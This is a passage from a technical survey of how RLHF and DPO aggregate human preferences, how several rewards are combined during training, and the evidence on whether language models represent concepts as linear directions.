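which is close to β/2 when β is large. They prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this when each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses. Nash learning achieves it exactly, with or without a KL limit. For RLHF without a KL limit, their proof has to use the straight-line bounds twice, so its upper bound is the square of the ratio. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

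| β | How often a user with the largest possible gap picks the better response | Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When β is 1, the relevant part of the curve is nearly straight, so pooling does little harm. For large β, the true worst case for RLHF without a KL limit is somewhere between about β and the order of β².

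With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially in β. The example that shows this has three responses, a, b and c, and most comparisons involve c. The majority likes c best and slightly prefers a to b, while a tiny minority cares only about b. Average utility is much higher for a than for b. But b wins against c slightly more often than a does, because the minority reliably picks b. The fitted scores mostly reflect comparisons with c, so b gets a higher score than a. If the starting policy almost never gives c, the KL limit effectively leaves only a and b, and RLHF picks b. When the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed β.

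Here the additive scores do cause harm, because RLHF has to fit three win rates with one score per response and loses accuracy on the pair that annotators rarely compare. With the same users and the same curve, Nash learning uses the win rates directly and keeps its distortion near β/2. The example also requires the compared responses to differ greatly from those that the starting policy gives. When the two match, Gölz and colleagues know only that the distortion can reach about β, and they leave the upper limit open. All of these results are worst cases, so they don't measure how much utility RLHF loses with actual annotators.

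### Recovering how much people care

The 90/10 error would disappear if developers knew how strongly each user felt. Aiyer and Shao study the case where each user compares the same pair several times. A user who picks A six times in ten has a weaker preference than one who picks B every time. If the smallest difference in average utility between two alternatives is Δ, the number of repeats needed per user grows only with log(1/Δ), and they prove that no method can improve on this rate.

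The obvious method estimates each user's gap within its allowed range and averages the estimates. It needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats because capping the estimates makes strong preferences look weaker on average. One of the better estimators uses H(wins) − H(losses), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. This behaves like the logarithm of wins over losses but stays finite when one side wins every time. In the 90/10 case, given enough users, it would rank B first once there were at least 21 repeats per user. Current platforms collect far fewer. A January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot responses, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

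Recording response times might be an easier way to learn the average preference of people who disagree. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when they care more. The model reduces to Bradley–Terry if response times are ignored, but including them recovers the average preference even when each annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. The method worked on synthetic data and on people's choices between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. It assumes that everyone has the same threshold, and nobody has tried it on chatbot comparisons, because standard datasets don't record response times.

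### Scores that are linear in fixed features

The Borda result assumes that the model can give each response any score. If developers keep a reward model's embedding fixed and train only the last layer, which takes a weighted sum, the score is linear in fixed features and the model cannot produce some rankings.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses, a, b and c, that have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2 respectively. With a positive weight, a linear reward model ranks them c, b, a, and with a negative weight it ranks them a, b, c. It cannot produce the other four of the six possible rankings, so it can never put b first.

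In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test linear reward models against two requirements from social choice theory. Pareto optimality, or unanimity, requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a linear model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, the fitted model produces that ranking. They prove that fitting linear scores with a convex loss, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can violate both requirements.

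Their counterexample has two groups of annotators, each with linear preferences. The larger group scores a response with features (x, y) as x + y, and the smaller group scores it as −x. The groups rank the responses a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0) in opposite orders. The best-fitting single linear reward model spaces the three scores evenly, which requires a positive weight on x and no weight on y. The counterexample then adds a near-copy of each response, with the copy of c at, for example, (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to c by 0.01. Adding the copies barely changes the fitted weights, so the model scores the copy of c lower than c because its x is lower.

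A linear model can respect the unanimous preference here, since either group's weights would rank the copy above c. It fails because minimizing the loss selects different weights, not because of the three-on-a-line problem.

### Is linearity to blame?

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that unanimity and majority consistency can fail even when the reward model's score is a polynomial of any fixed degree rather than linear. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, given suitable bounds on their weights. The proofs fix the size of the model first, then construct a set of responses large enough to make it fail. A model that could give every response its own score would respect unanimity, as the Borda count does. Limited flexibility is therefore part of the cause of these failures, and linear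 scores are the simplest case of it.

Hollender and Kraiczy then keep the linear model and change the data. Each comparison has a direction and a length, given by the difference between the two responses' features. Disagreement between annotators discourages large weights. This roughly limits how much the model can fit, and the comparisons that are long or in common directions affect the fit most. In the counterexample, the difference between c and its copy is tiny, so it hardly affects the fit. If comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length, linear scores always respect unanimity, provided at least two annotators differ. Covering all directions evenly isn't enough without equal length. Majority consistency can still fail, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable, since it would make the model switch completely from one group's preferences to another's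 once the second group's share passes 50%.

So unbalanced data is partly responsible for the reversed unanimous preferences. The guarantee applies to an idealized, continuous spread of comparisons. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but they may need new data to balance the directions.

Nasipuri and colleagues change the fitting method instead. They add a correction, called slack, to each response's linear score and find the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. In the example with three responses on a line, a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 on b give scores of 0, 2.001 and 2, which puts b first. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them. Slack doesn't help with responses the model hasn't seen, so a second version also penalizes the linear part for every comparison it gets wrong without slack. Developers would deploy only the linear part.

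The test used rankings from the Habermas Machine, a language-model system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. Five people ranked four statements on each topic, and each trial used 500 topics. The reported 16.12% reduction in violations is a drop of 16.12 percentage points.

| Linear model | All violations | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
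|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Slack method, slack removed | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Both rows use linear scores on the same features, so linearity accounts for at most 1.39 of the 17.51 points. The rest comes from how the Bradley–Terry model was fitted. Some of the model's violations of majority preferences might remain even with unrestricted scores, because a Borda count ranking can differ from majority preferences. The percentages were measured on the comparisons used for fitting, and the experiment doesn't test whether the advantage carries over to new responses.

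### Claims about "human preferences"

If a reward model can give each response any score and pairs are sampled evenly, a response with a higher score wins more often, on average, against the other responses in the data. This still holds when the annotators' preferences are pooled, but only for those annotators and those comparisons. The scores also preserve any preference that all the annotators share, though a model limited to fixed features can reverse it.

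A reward model can give the higher score to a response that most people don't prefer, even when there are only two responses. If 40% of people strongly prefer A and 60% prefer B by 0.2 in log-odds, A wins 67% of the comparisons, so the model scores A higher. The pooled win rate depends on both how many people prefer a response and how reliably they choose it.

We can conclude that a higher-scoring response is better for people on average only if people disagree to a similar degree about every response, or if their choices are noisy enough to keep σ nearly linear. We must also be able to compare utilities between people, but a person's log-odds depend on how consistently they choose as well as on their utilities. Adding utilities across people requires a separate argument, such as the economist John Harsanyi's.

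## Weighted sums of several rewards

Harsanyi's argument is also the main defence of a different sum, which developers take when they score one response on several criteria. They may have one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, a rule that checks length, and a list of rubric items. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so they usually choose weights and train on

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

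A weighted sum fixes the trade-off between rewards. With weights of 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for harmlessness, a one-point gain in helpfulness always offsets a three-point loss in harmlessness. The sum also leaves out interactions between rewards, so if one of them favors brevity, a short wrong answer gets the same bonus for its length as a short correct one.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi considered a group choosing between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. His theorem has three premises:

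- Each member's preferences maximize the expected value of some utility function.
- The group's preferences do the same.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. By the third premise, the group's utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. If we flip a fair coin to choose between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two. By the second premise, the same is true of the group's utility. A function that always averages in this way when lotteries are mixed is linear, apart from the constant. The weights are positive if we also assume that the group prefers what its members prefer.

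We can apply the theorem to a reward by replacing people with criteria, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) does for reinforcement learning. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a version that considers only the lotteries a policy can produce.

The usual objection is that the premises are less convincing here. The third is plausible for people, because nobody loses when everyone is indifferent, but that reason doesn't apply to a harmlessness score. Suppose one policy always gives a response that scores 0.5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another flips a coin between a response that scores (1, 0) and one that scores (0, 1). Both policies have the same average scores, so the third premise requires indifference between them. A developer who needs every response to be acceptable on both criteria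 will prefer the first policy, and that preference is not irrational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes expected utility itself as a standard for what an AI system should do.

Even when the parties are people, the theorem assumes that they agree on probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that a fixed weighted sum is inappropriate when the parties' beliefs differ. The theorem also doesn't supply the weights, and it applies to utilities that represent choices between lotteries. Nobody has shown that reward model scores are utilities of that kind.

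### A policy that no weights select

Suppose a developer can choose between three policies, whose average scores on two rewards are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None beats another on both rewards, so all three are on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. If the first reward has weight w and the second 1 − w, the policies' weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. At least one of the first two sums is always 0.5 or more, so the third policy never has the highest weighted sum.

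When a Pareto front curves inward, only its endpoints can have the highest weighted score, so no choice of weights selects the compromises between them. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to abandon weighted sums for language models.

But a language model can randomize. If it follows the first policy half the time and the second half the time, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the third policy's (0.4, 0.4) on both rewards. The third policy was on the front only because we had left out mixtures. In general, a policy's average reward is the sum over responses of probability times reward, which is linear in the probabilities. Mixing two policies can therefore give any point on the straight line between their scores. This means the attainable scores form a convex set, one that contains the line between any two of its points, so the front has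 no inward curves that maximizing a weighted sum would miss.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same for policies that act over many steps, contradicting what researchers had believed for more than a decade. They assume finite sets of states and actions. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) stresses that the result requires policies that can randomize.

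Finding the mixture is harder in practice than the theorem suggests. With equal weights, the policies (1, 0) and (0, 1) and every mixture of them have the same weighted score, so the algorithm could return any of them. With a weight of 0.51 on either reward, it returns a pure policy. According to Lu, Herman and Yu, this instability and most algorithms' bias towards deterministic policies are why weighted sums had seemed unable to find compromises.

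### When every response must be acceptable

The mixture has good average rewards, but its every response scores zero on one of the two. If a user asks about a dangerous chemical, the mixture gives full instructions half the time and refuses the other half. The (0.4, 0.4) policy might explain the hazards and safe handling every time, which many developers would prefer.

They can get that preference by applying a non-linear function to each response's rewards before averaging. If the function takes the lower of the two rewards, the three policies score 0, 0 and 0.4, and the mixture scores 0. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain) studies this kind of objective for tasks with many steps, where the algorithm must track the rewards accumulated so far. A reward model scores a whole response at once, so in ordinary RLHF the developer only has to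 replace the sum with a different formula. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead redefines the Pareto front by comparing whole distributions of rewards, not just their averages.

So the convexity result resolves the geometric objection only for developers who care about averages. For other developers, the weighted sum is the wrong objective, and optimizing it better won't help.

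### The KL penalty makes rewards add in log-probability

The exact optimum under a KL penalty, on which DPO also relies, gives each response y its starting probability times exp(R(y)/β), up to a constant, with β again the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + (w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y))/β − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same form. Each reward adds wᵢrᵢ/β to a response's log-probability, whatever the other rewards are. A high enough score for helpfulness can therefore make up for any finite score for harm.

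The penalty also removes the instability. Suppose each of the three policies always gives one response, the starting policy gives the three responses equally often, and β is 0.1.

| Weight on the first reward | Response (1, 0) | Response (0, 1) | Response (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |
| 0.6 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 0.8 | 98.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

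The policy now changes smoothly with the weights. It also depends on the starting policy. If the starting policy gave the compromise 90% of the time and the others 5% each, equal weights would still produce the compromise 77% of the time.

In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show that with a KL penalty in each objective, every point on the Pareto front is the unique optimum for some choice of weights. They also note that evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced policies. In the table, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 68 percentage points to the first response's share, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds only 19. Their method estimates how fast the policy moves along the front as the weights change, and spaces the weights accordingly.

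### Do trained networks reach the convex set?

These results assume that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the optimum. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that real training is different, because the mapping from a network's parameters to its rewards is highly non-convex, and that no fixed reward weights can find the best trade-offs. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) attributes irregular results from sweeping the reward weights in an alignment task to the same non-convexity.

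The argument conflates non-convexity in the training problem with non-convexity in the set of attainable rewards. A complicated mapping from parameters to rewards can make training get stuck, but it doesn't by itself make the set of attainable rewards non-convex. Jiang and colleagues' problem is non-convex in the policy but becomes convex after a change of variables. A developer can also produce any mixture of two trained models by choosing between them at random for each request, even if no single network could represent that mixture.

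Some evidence suggests that the fronts of trained models are convex. *Panacea* (2024) trains one language model that takes the weights as an input, and reports smooth convex fronts for helpfulness and harmlessness with 7-billion-parameter Llama models. This evidence is limited because a perfectly optimized weighted sum finds only points on the outer convex boundary and would miss any dents. Tchebycheff scalarization, described below, is a better check because it can find points inside dents. In two comparisons using DPO, it covered slightly less of the space of trade-offs than the weighted sum (0.317 against 0.322, and 0.334 against 0.337). If there were large dents, we would expect it to have covered more.

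Trained networks probably do fall short of the ideal front, but the experiments so far don't show that an inward-curving front is the reason.

### Cross-objective interference

Training on a weighted sum can raise the total while one of its components falls. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) explains that, for a small training step, the change in a reward's average is proportional to the reward's covariance with the total. The average falls if responses with a higher total tend to score lower on that reward. In the three-response example, the two rewards are negatively correlated. With a weight of 0.4 on the first reward, its covariance with the total is negative, and its average falls from 0.47 to 0.15 despite the positive weight.

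They trained three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on math problems, rewarding accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared nine existing ways of combining rewards and one of their own, and counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models.

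To check whether the other rewards caused the drop in accuracy, they also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 under the weighted sum of all three rewards. Accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak when it was the only reward and 0.141 when all three were used, so most of the larger drop came from combining the rewards. Other tasks failed more severely. On a summarization task, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054 while their faithfulness rose.

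On the Qwen2.5 models, non-linear methods also lost at least 0.10 from peak accuracy, so linearity is not the main cause of interference there. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the fixed weighted sum showed interference, losing 0.20, while Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, lost 0.04. COVER also sums weighted rewards, but it raises a reward's weight when that reward's covariance with the training signal gets too low. So even on this model, changing the weights during training was enough to avoid interference without giving up the sum.

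The covariance rule doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy on the math problems. Fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance for accuracy, yet accuracy still fell from its peak. The rule describes one small training step, and Lu and Jiang suggest that training can also stall near solutions that favour the easier objectives.

### Dynamic weights

Lu, Wang and colleagues change the weights throughout training. One of their methods gives more weight to a reward when improving it also helps the others or when the model still has much to learn about it. They tested this method on math problems with Qwen3-8B, using the same three objectives, and compared it with three sets of fixed weights. The results with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, were as follows.

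| Weights | Accuracy | Response length (tokens) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring efficiency | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Dynamic | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

Responses became about a fifth shorter with no loss of accuracy. But in a separate experiment with different training settings, including a constant learning rate, the fixed weights favouring efficiency reached 0.837, 650 tokens and 0.970, almost the same result. So the comparison doesn't show that fixed weights can't reach such trade-offs. With another algorithm, REINFORCE, dynamic weights also improved accuracy, from at most 0.764 to 0.802. The researchers report limited gains on two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shortening responses consistently reduced accuracy.

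An earlier alternative, PAMA, has done badly in later tests. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) reported that it consistently beat a fixed weighted sum. Lu, Wang and colleagues reimplemented it because the code was not public, and their version reached an accuracy of only 0.36 with GRPO. Lu and Jiang also found that it failed to learn.

### Normalizing each reward before adding

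GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If developers add up the rewards first, this normalization discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Totals of 0 and 1 normalize to −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 normalize to the same values, although the second response now satisfies both criteria.

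Adding the rewards first also makes each reward's influence depend on its variance as well as its weight. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, notes that a reward with a large variance can dominate the total even when the others have substantial weights.

GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds them. In the example, totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was learning to call software tools, GDPO raised its average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% without it, and fewer of its responses exceeded the length limit. GDPO did not do better in every comparison. Where it helped, it still added the rewards, so the problem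 was the order of adding and normalizing.

A second experiment in the same work does count against additivity. With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many AIME responses were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The model still learned the length reward first because it was easier. The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers, which amounts to multiplying it by the correctness reward, an interaction term. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and changes in the weight now had a steady effect on length. The share of responses that were too long also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from a looser length limit.

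### Tchebycheff scalarization, constraints and portfolios

Tchebycheff scalarization replaces the sum with a minimum. It maximizes

min over i of λᵢ(Jᵢ − zᵢ),

where Jᵢ is the policy's average reward on objective i, zᵢ is an ideal value that no policy exceeds, and λᵢ is the weight. Training therefore works on whichever objective has the largest weighted shortfall. With ideals of 1 and equal weights of 0.5, the policies (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score −0.5, and (0.4, 0.4) scores −0.3, so this method selects the compromise that no weighted sum could. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build a training algorithm on the same idea.

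If mixtures are allowed, though, the coin flip has the highest score, −0.25. The minimum here is over average rewards, so it protects individual responses no better than the sum does. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, that the best policy for any strictly increasing function of K averages can be a mixture of at most K deterministic policies, each on the Pareto front. To protect individual responses, developers have to take the minimum for each response before averaging.

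A constraint lets the developer set a required level instead of an exchange rate, for example by maximizing helpfulness while keeping average harmlessness at 0.4 or more. The usual Lagrangian method still trains on a weighted sum, but raises the weight on harmlessness when the policy falls below the required level and lowers it when the policy exceeds it. In the example, the best mixture averages 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, and again each of its responses fails on one criterion. In Lu and Jiang's experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods had the highest final accuracy, 0.44, but their responses were three to four times as long as COVER's.

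Developers rarely know what weights they want, a different difficulty that portfolios of policies address. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, note that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not get what they intended from weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Their algorithm, PALM, produces a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every choice of weights. A small set is enough because a policy trained for one set of weights also does well for similar weights. PALM lays a grid over the possible weights, trains a new policy only where the existing ones might not be good enough, and then removes redundant policies.

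For d rewards, the portfolio contains at most d(2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d−1) policies, where smaller values of μ and α give a closer approximation. This bound is loose, allowing about 560 policies for two rewards with μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. In experiments, PALM's portfolios generally came closer to the optimum than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights. But the optimum is still defined by a weighted sum, so a portfolio may contain no suitable policy for a user who needs every response to be acceptable on both criteria.

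### Reading the weights as importance

A weight is meaningful only relative to its reward's units, because multiplying a reward by ten and dividing its weight by ten gives the same policy. So a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness doesn't mean that helpfulness makes up three quarters of what the developer values. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the units depend on how consistently the annotators chose. Even with agreed units, the weights give only the exchange rate between rewards at the policy that training reaches. If the Pareto front is smooth and that policy is an exact optimum, a small gain in the first reward means losing w₁/w₂ times as much of the second. We can conclude that someone would accept the same rate elsewhere on the front only if we assume that their values are a weighted sum. The DeepSeek-R1 result is another reason to be careful when interpreting weights, since halving the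 weight on length hardly changed the model's behaviour.

Claiming that a trained policy is the best one for a person's values requires the same assumption, and also requires that the person care only about averages. Neither assumption is needed to show that an exact optimum is on the Pareto front when all the weights are positive, because any policy that did better on one reward and no worse on the others would have a higher total. Developers can also use the weights simply as controls, by training several models, measuring each reward separately, reading some of the responses, and choosing the model they prefer.

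## Whether language models represent concepts as directions

Reward scores and reward weights affect a model through training, while linear probes and steering vectors work on the activations of a trained model. Researchers usually justify probes and steering vectors by the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If a model has a direction for French, activations should lie further along it the more strongly the text indicates French. The hypothesis has several versions, and the evidence for them differs.

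### Versions of the hypothesis

In the strong version, a network represents every concept it uses as a direction, so one clear counterexample refutes it. In the weak version, a network represents some concepts this way. Lee and colleagues point out that counterexamples can't refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the concept in question.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims about a single concept, such as the change from male to female:

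- **Subspace:** the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman", and to the same difference for every other such pair.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept's log-odds from an activation.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to an activation changes this concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

They prove how these claims connect at the last layer. There the model has an output vector u for each word, and the word's probability is proportional to exp(h·u), where h is the activation and h·u is the sum of the products of their entries. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore

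h · (u_queen − u_king),

which is linear in h whatever the network has learned. If the differences for all the word pairs are parallel, one direction reads the concept for all of them, so the subspace claim about output vectors implies the measurement claim. The intervention claim needs a vector of its own. Its product with the direction that reads the target concept must be positive, and its product with the direction that reads any unrelated concept must be zero.

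### Why a direction that reads a concept may not change it

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the concepts "cat" and "happy" to illustrate the difference between the direction that detects a concept and the direction that adds it. In the example, "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) detects "cat" perfectly, because its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and with (1, 1) is 0. The perfect probe for "happy" has weights (0, 1). Adding the cat probe's weights to the activation raises the cat probe's output by 2 and lowers the happy probe's output by 1. Changing "cat" alone requires adding (1, 0), which points 45 degrees away from the cat probe's weights.

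A probe and a steering vector are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they change differently when the units of the activations change. If we record the first entry of every activation in units ten times smaller, that entry becomes ten times larger. The steering vector's first entry must also become ten times larger, while the probe's first weight must become ten times smaller. This changes the angle between the two vectors even though the network is the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that using a probe as a steering vector, or the reverse, requires a choice of geometry, which studies often leave unstated.

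Park and colleagues make that choice explicitly. They measure angles so that unrelated concepts are perpendicular, and prove that the directions for reading and changing a concept then coincide. In Llama 2 7B, their estimate of this geometry made many unrelated concepts nearly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues note that random vectors are also nearly perpendicular in spaces with thousands of dimensions, which weakens this evidence.

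Training data can also make the two directions differ. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts in the data are more often about men, a probe for French may learn to use signs of maleness. Adding the probe's weights to an activation could then change the sex of the people in the text as well as the language.

*On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) studies a small network with one attention layer, trained to output the largest number it has seen so far. A linear probe read a number's value from its 128-entry vector almost perfectly, explaining 98.1% of the variance. But the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the direction the network mainly uses to compare numbers (1 would mean the same direction, 0 perpendicular).

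They then replaced parts of a number's vector with those of a larger number. Replacing only the part along the comparison direction made the network treat the original number as larger at 40% of the positions tested, but it output the new number at under 1%. Replacing everything else made the network output the new number at 92% of positions but changed the ordering at under 3%. This is a minimal model, so the result shows that a network can use different parts of a vector to compare a number and to output it, but not how often this happens in large language models.

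### Why training might produce directions

The output layer makes the log-odds between two words a linear function of the last activation. It doesn't make the difference between "king" and "queen" parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman", but *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why training might make them parallel.

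Some prompts give no hint of a person's sex. Suppose the model has learned that, in all these prompts, the odds of "queen" to "king" equal the odds of "woman" to "man". Then h · (u_queen − u_king) equals h · (u_woman − u_man) for each prompt's activation h, so the two difference vectors can differ only by a vector orthogonal to all these activations. The odds are equal if sex is independent of the other concepts in the training data.

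The other reason applies when the prompt does settle the person's sex. The model then has to push the probability of the wrong word towards zero, which means separating two classes of activations. If the activations stay fixed, gradient descent pushes the difference for every word pair towards the same direction, the one that separates the classes by the widest margin.

Both proofs use a simplified model in which each concept is either present or absent and each word reveals which concepts are present. Like the proofs by Park and colleagues, they cover only the last layer, because it is the only one where a single linear step leads from the activation to the word probabilities. For earlier layers, Garg and colleagues quote an informal argument from earlier work. Each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, so it can pick out a concept in one step if the concept is a direction.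 This makes directions convenient, but it doesn't prove that training produces them.

The evidence doesn't match the proofs well either. The proofs apply to the last layer, but Lee and colleagues report that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for traits such as refusal and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Non-linear forms have turned up most often in the last layer, and nobody has explained this mismatch.

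### Analogies, circles and spirals

Early support for the idea that language models represent concepts as directions came from word vectors. To complete "man is to woman as king is to …", researchers subtracted the vector for "man" from the one for "woman", added the vector for "king", and looked for the word whose vector was nearest the result. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly got 75% of such analogies right on one test. On a larger test, its accuracy was below 30%.

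For neural networks, Lee and colleagues collect results of several kinds.

| Form found | Concept | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 small, Pythia |
| Direction | Latitude and longitude of places | Llama 2, Pythia |
| Circle | Days of the week, months of the year | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
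| Spiral | Elements of the periodic table | Llama 3 70B |
| Concentric layers | Position in a sequence | GRU, an older type of network |
| No linear form found | Rarely mentioned relations, such as company to CEO | GPT-J, OLMo 7B |

We can't use this table to estimate what share of concepts are linear, because researchers chose which concepts to test. The result may also depend on how they define the concept, as an experiment on the board game Othello showed. The last row comes from a study that tested whether a linear function could turn the activation for a subject into the activation for the related object. This worked for relations that appear often in the training data, such as country to capital. It failed for company to CEO even though the models had learned those pairs well, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain the failure.

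Circular representations are the best-known counterexample to the strong version of the claim that language models represent concepts as directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circles to compute answers such as which day comes two days after Monday. A circle works well for this because moving forward one day is the same rotation from any starting day, whereas no fixed vector can be added to every day to reach the next. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday to the point for Thursday gives a point whose angle is between those of Wednesday and Thursday, rather than Friday's.

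Engels and colleagues also reported that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time, so a point between Monday and Tuesday might represent late Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that the circle consists of seven separate states. Adding a clock time to a prompt moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as much.

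Moving the activation around the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Moving it off the circle, along the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Most of the variation with clock time lay along a single direction nearly perpendicular to the circle. So the same activations contain a circle for the day and something close to a line for the hour.

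Even when a concept has a curved form, a network may use only a straight part of it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two two-digit numbers. The numbers lie on a curved surface in the model's activations, but the comparison depends mainly on one direction for each number. An attention head copies the first number to the second number's position, where the model adds the two representations. Neurons in the next layers then compare the numbers, first within limited ranges and then overall. Changing the activation only within the plane of the two directions predictably changed the model's answer. So a curved surface is not evidence that a linear method will fail on a particular task.

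### Superposition: more concepts than dimensions

A model with 4,096 numbers in each activation has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and it probably needs to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store the extra concepts in directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This can work because any one text expresses few of the concepts.

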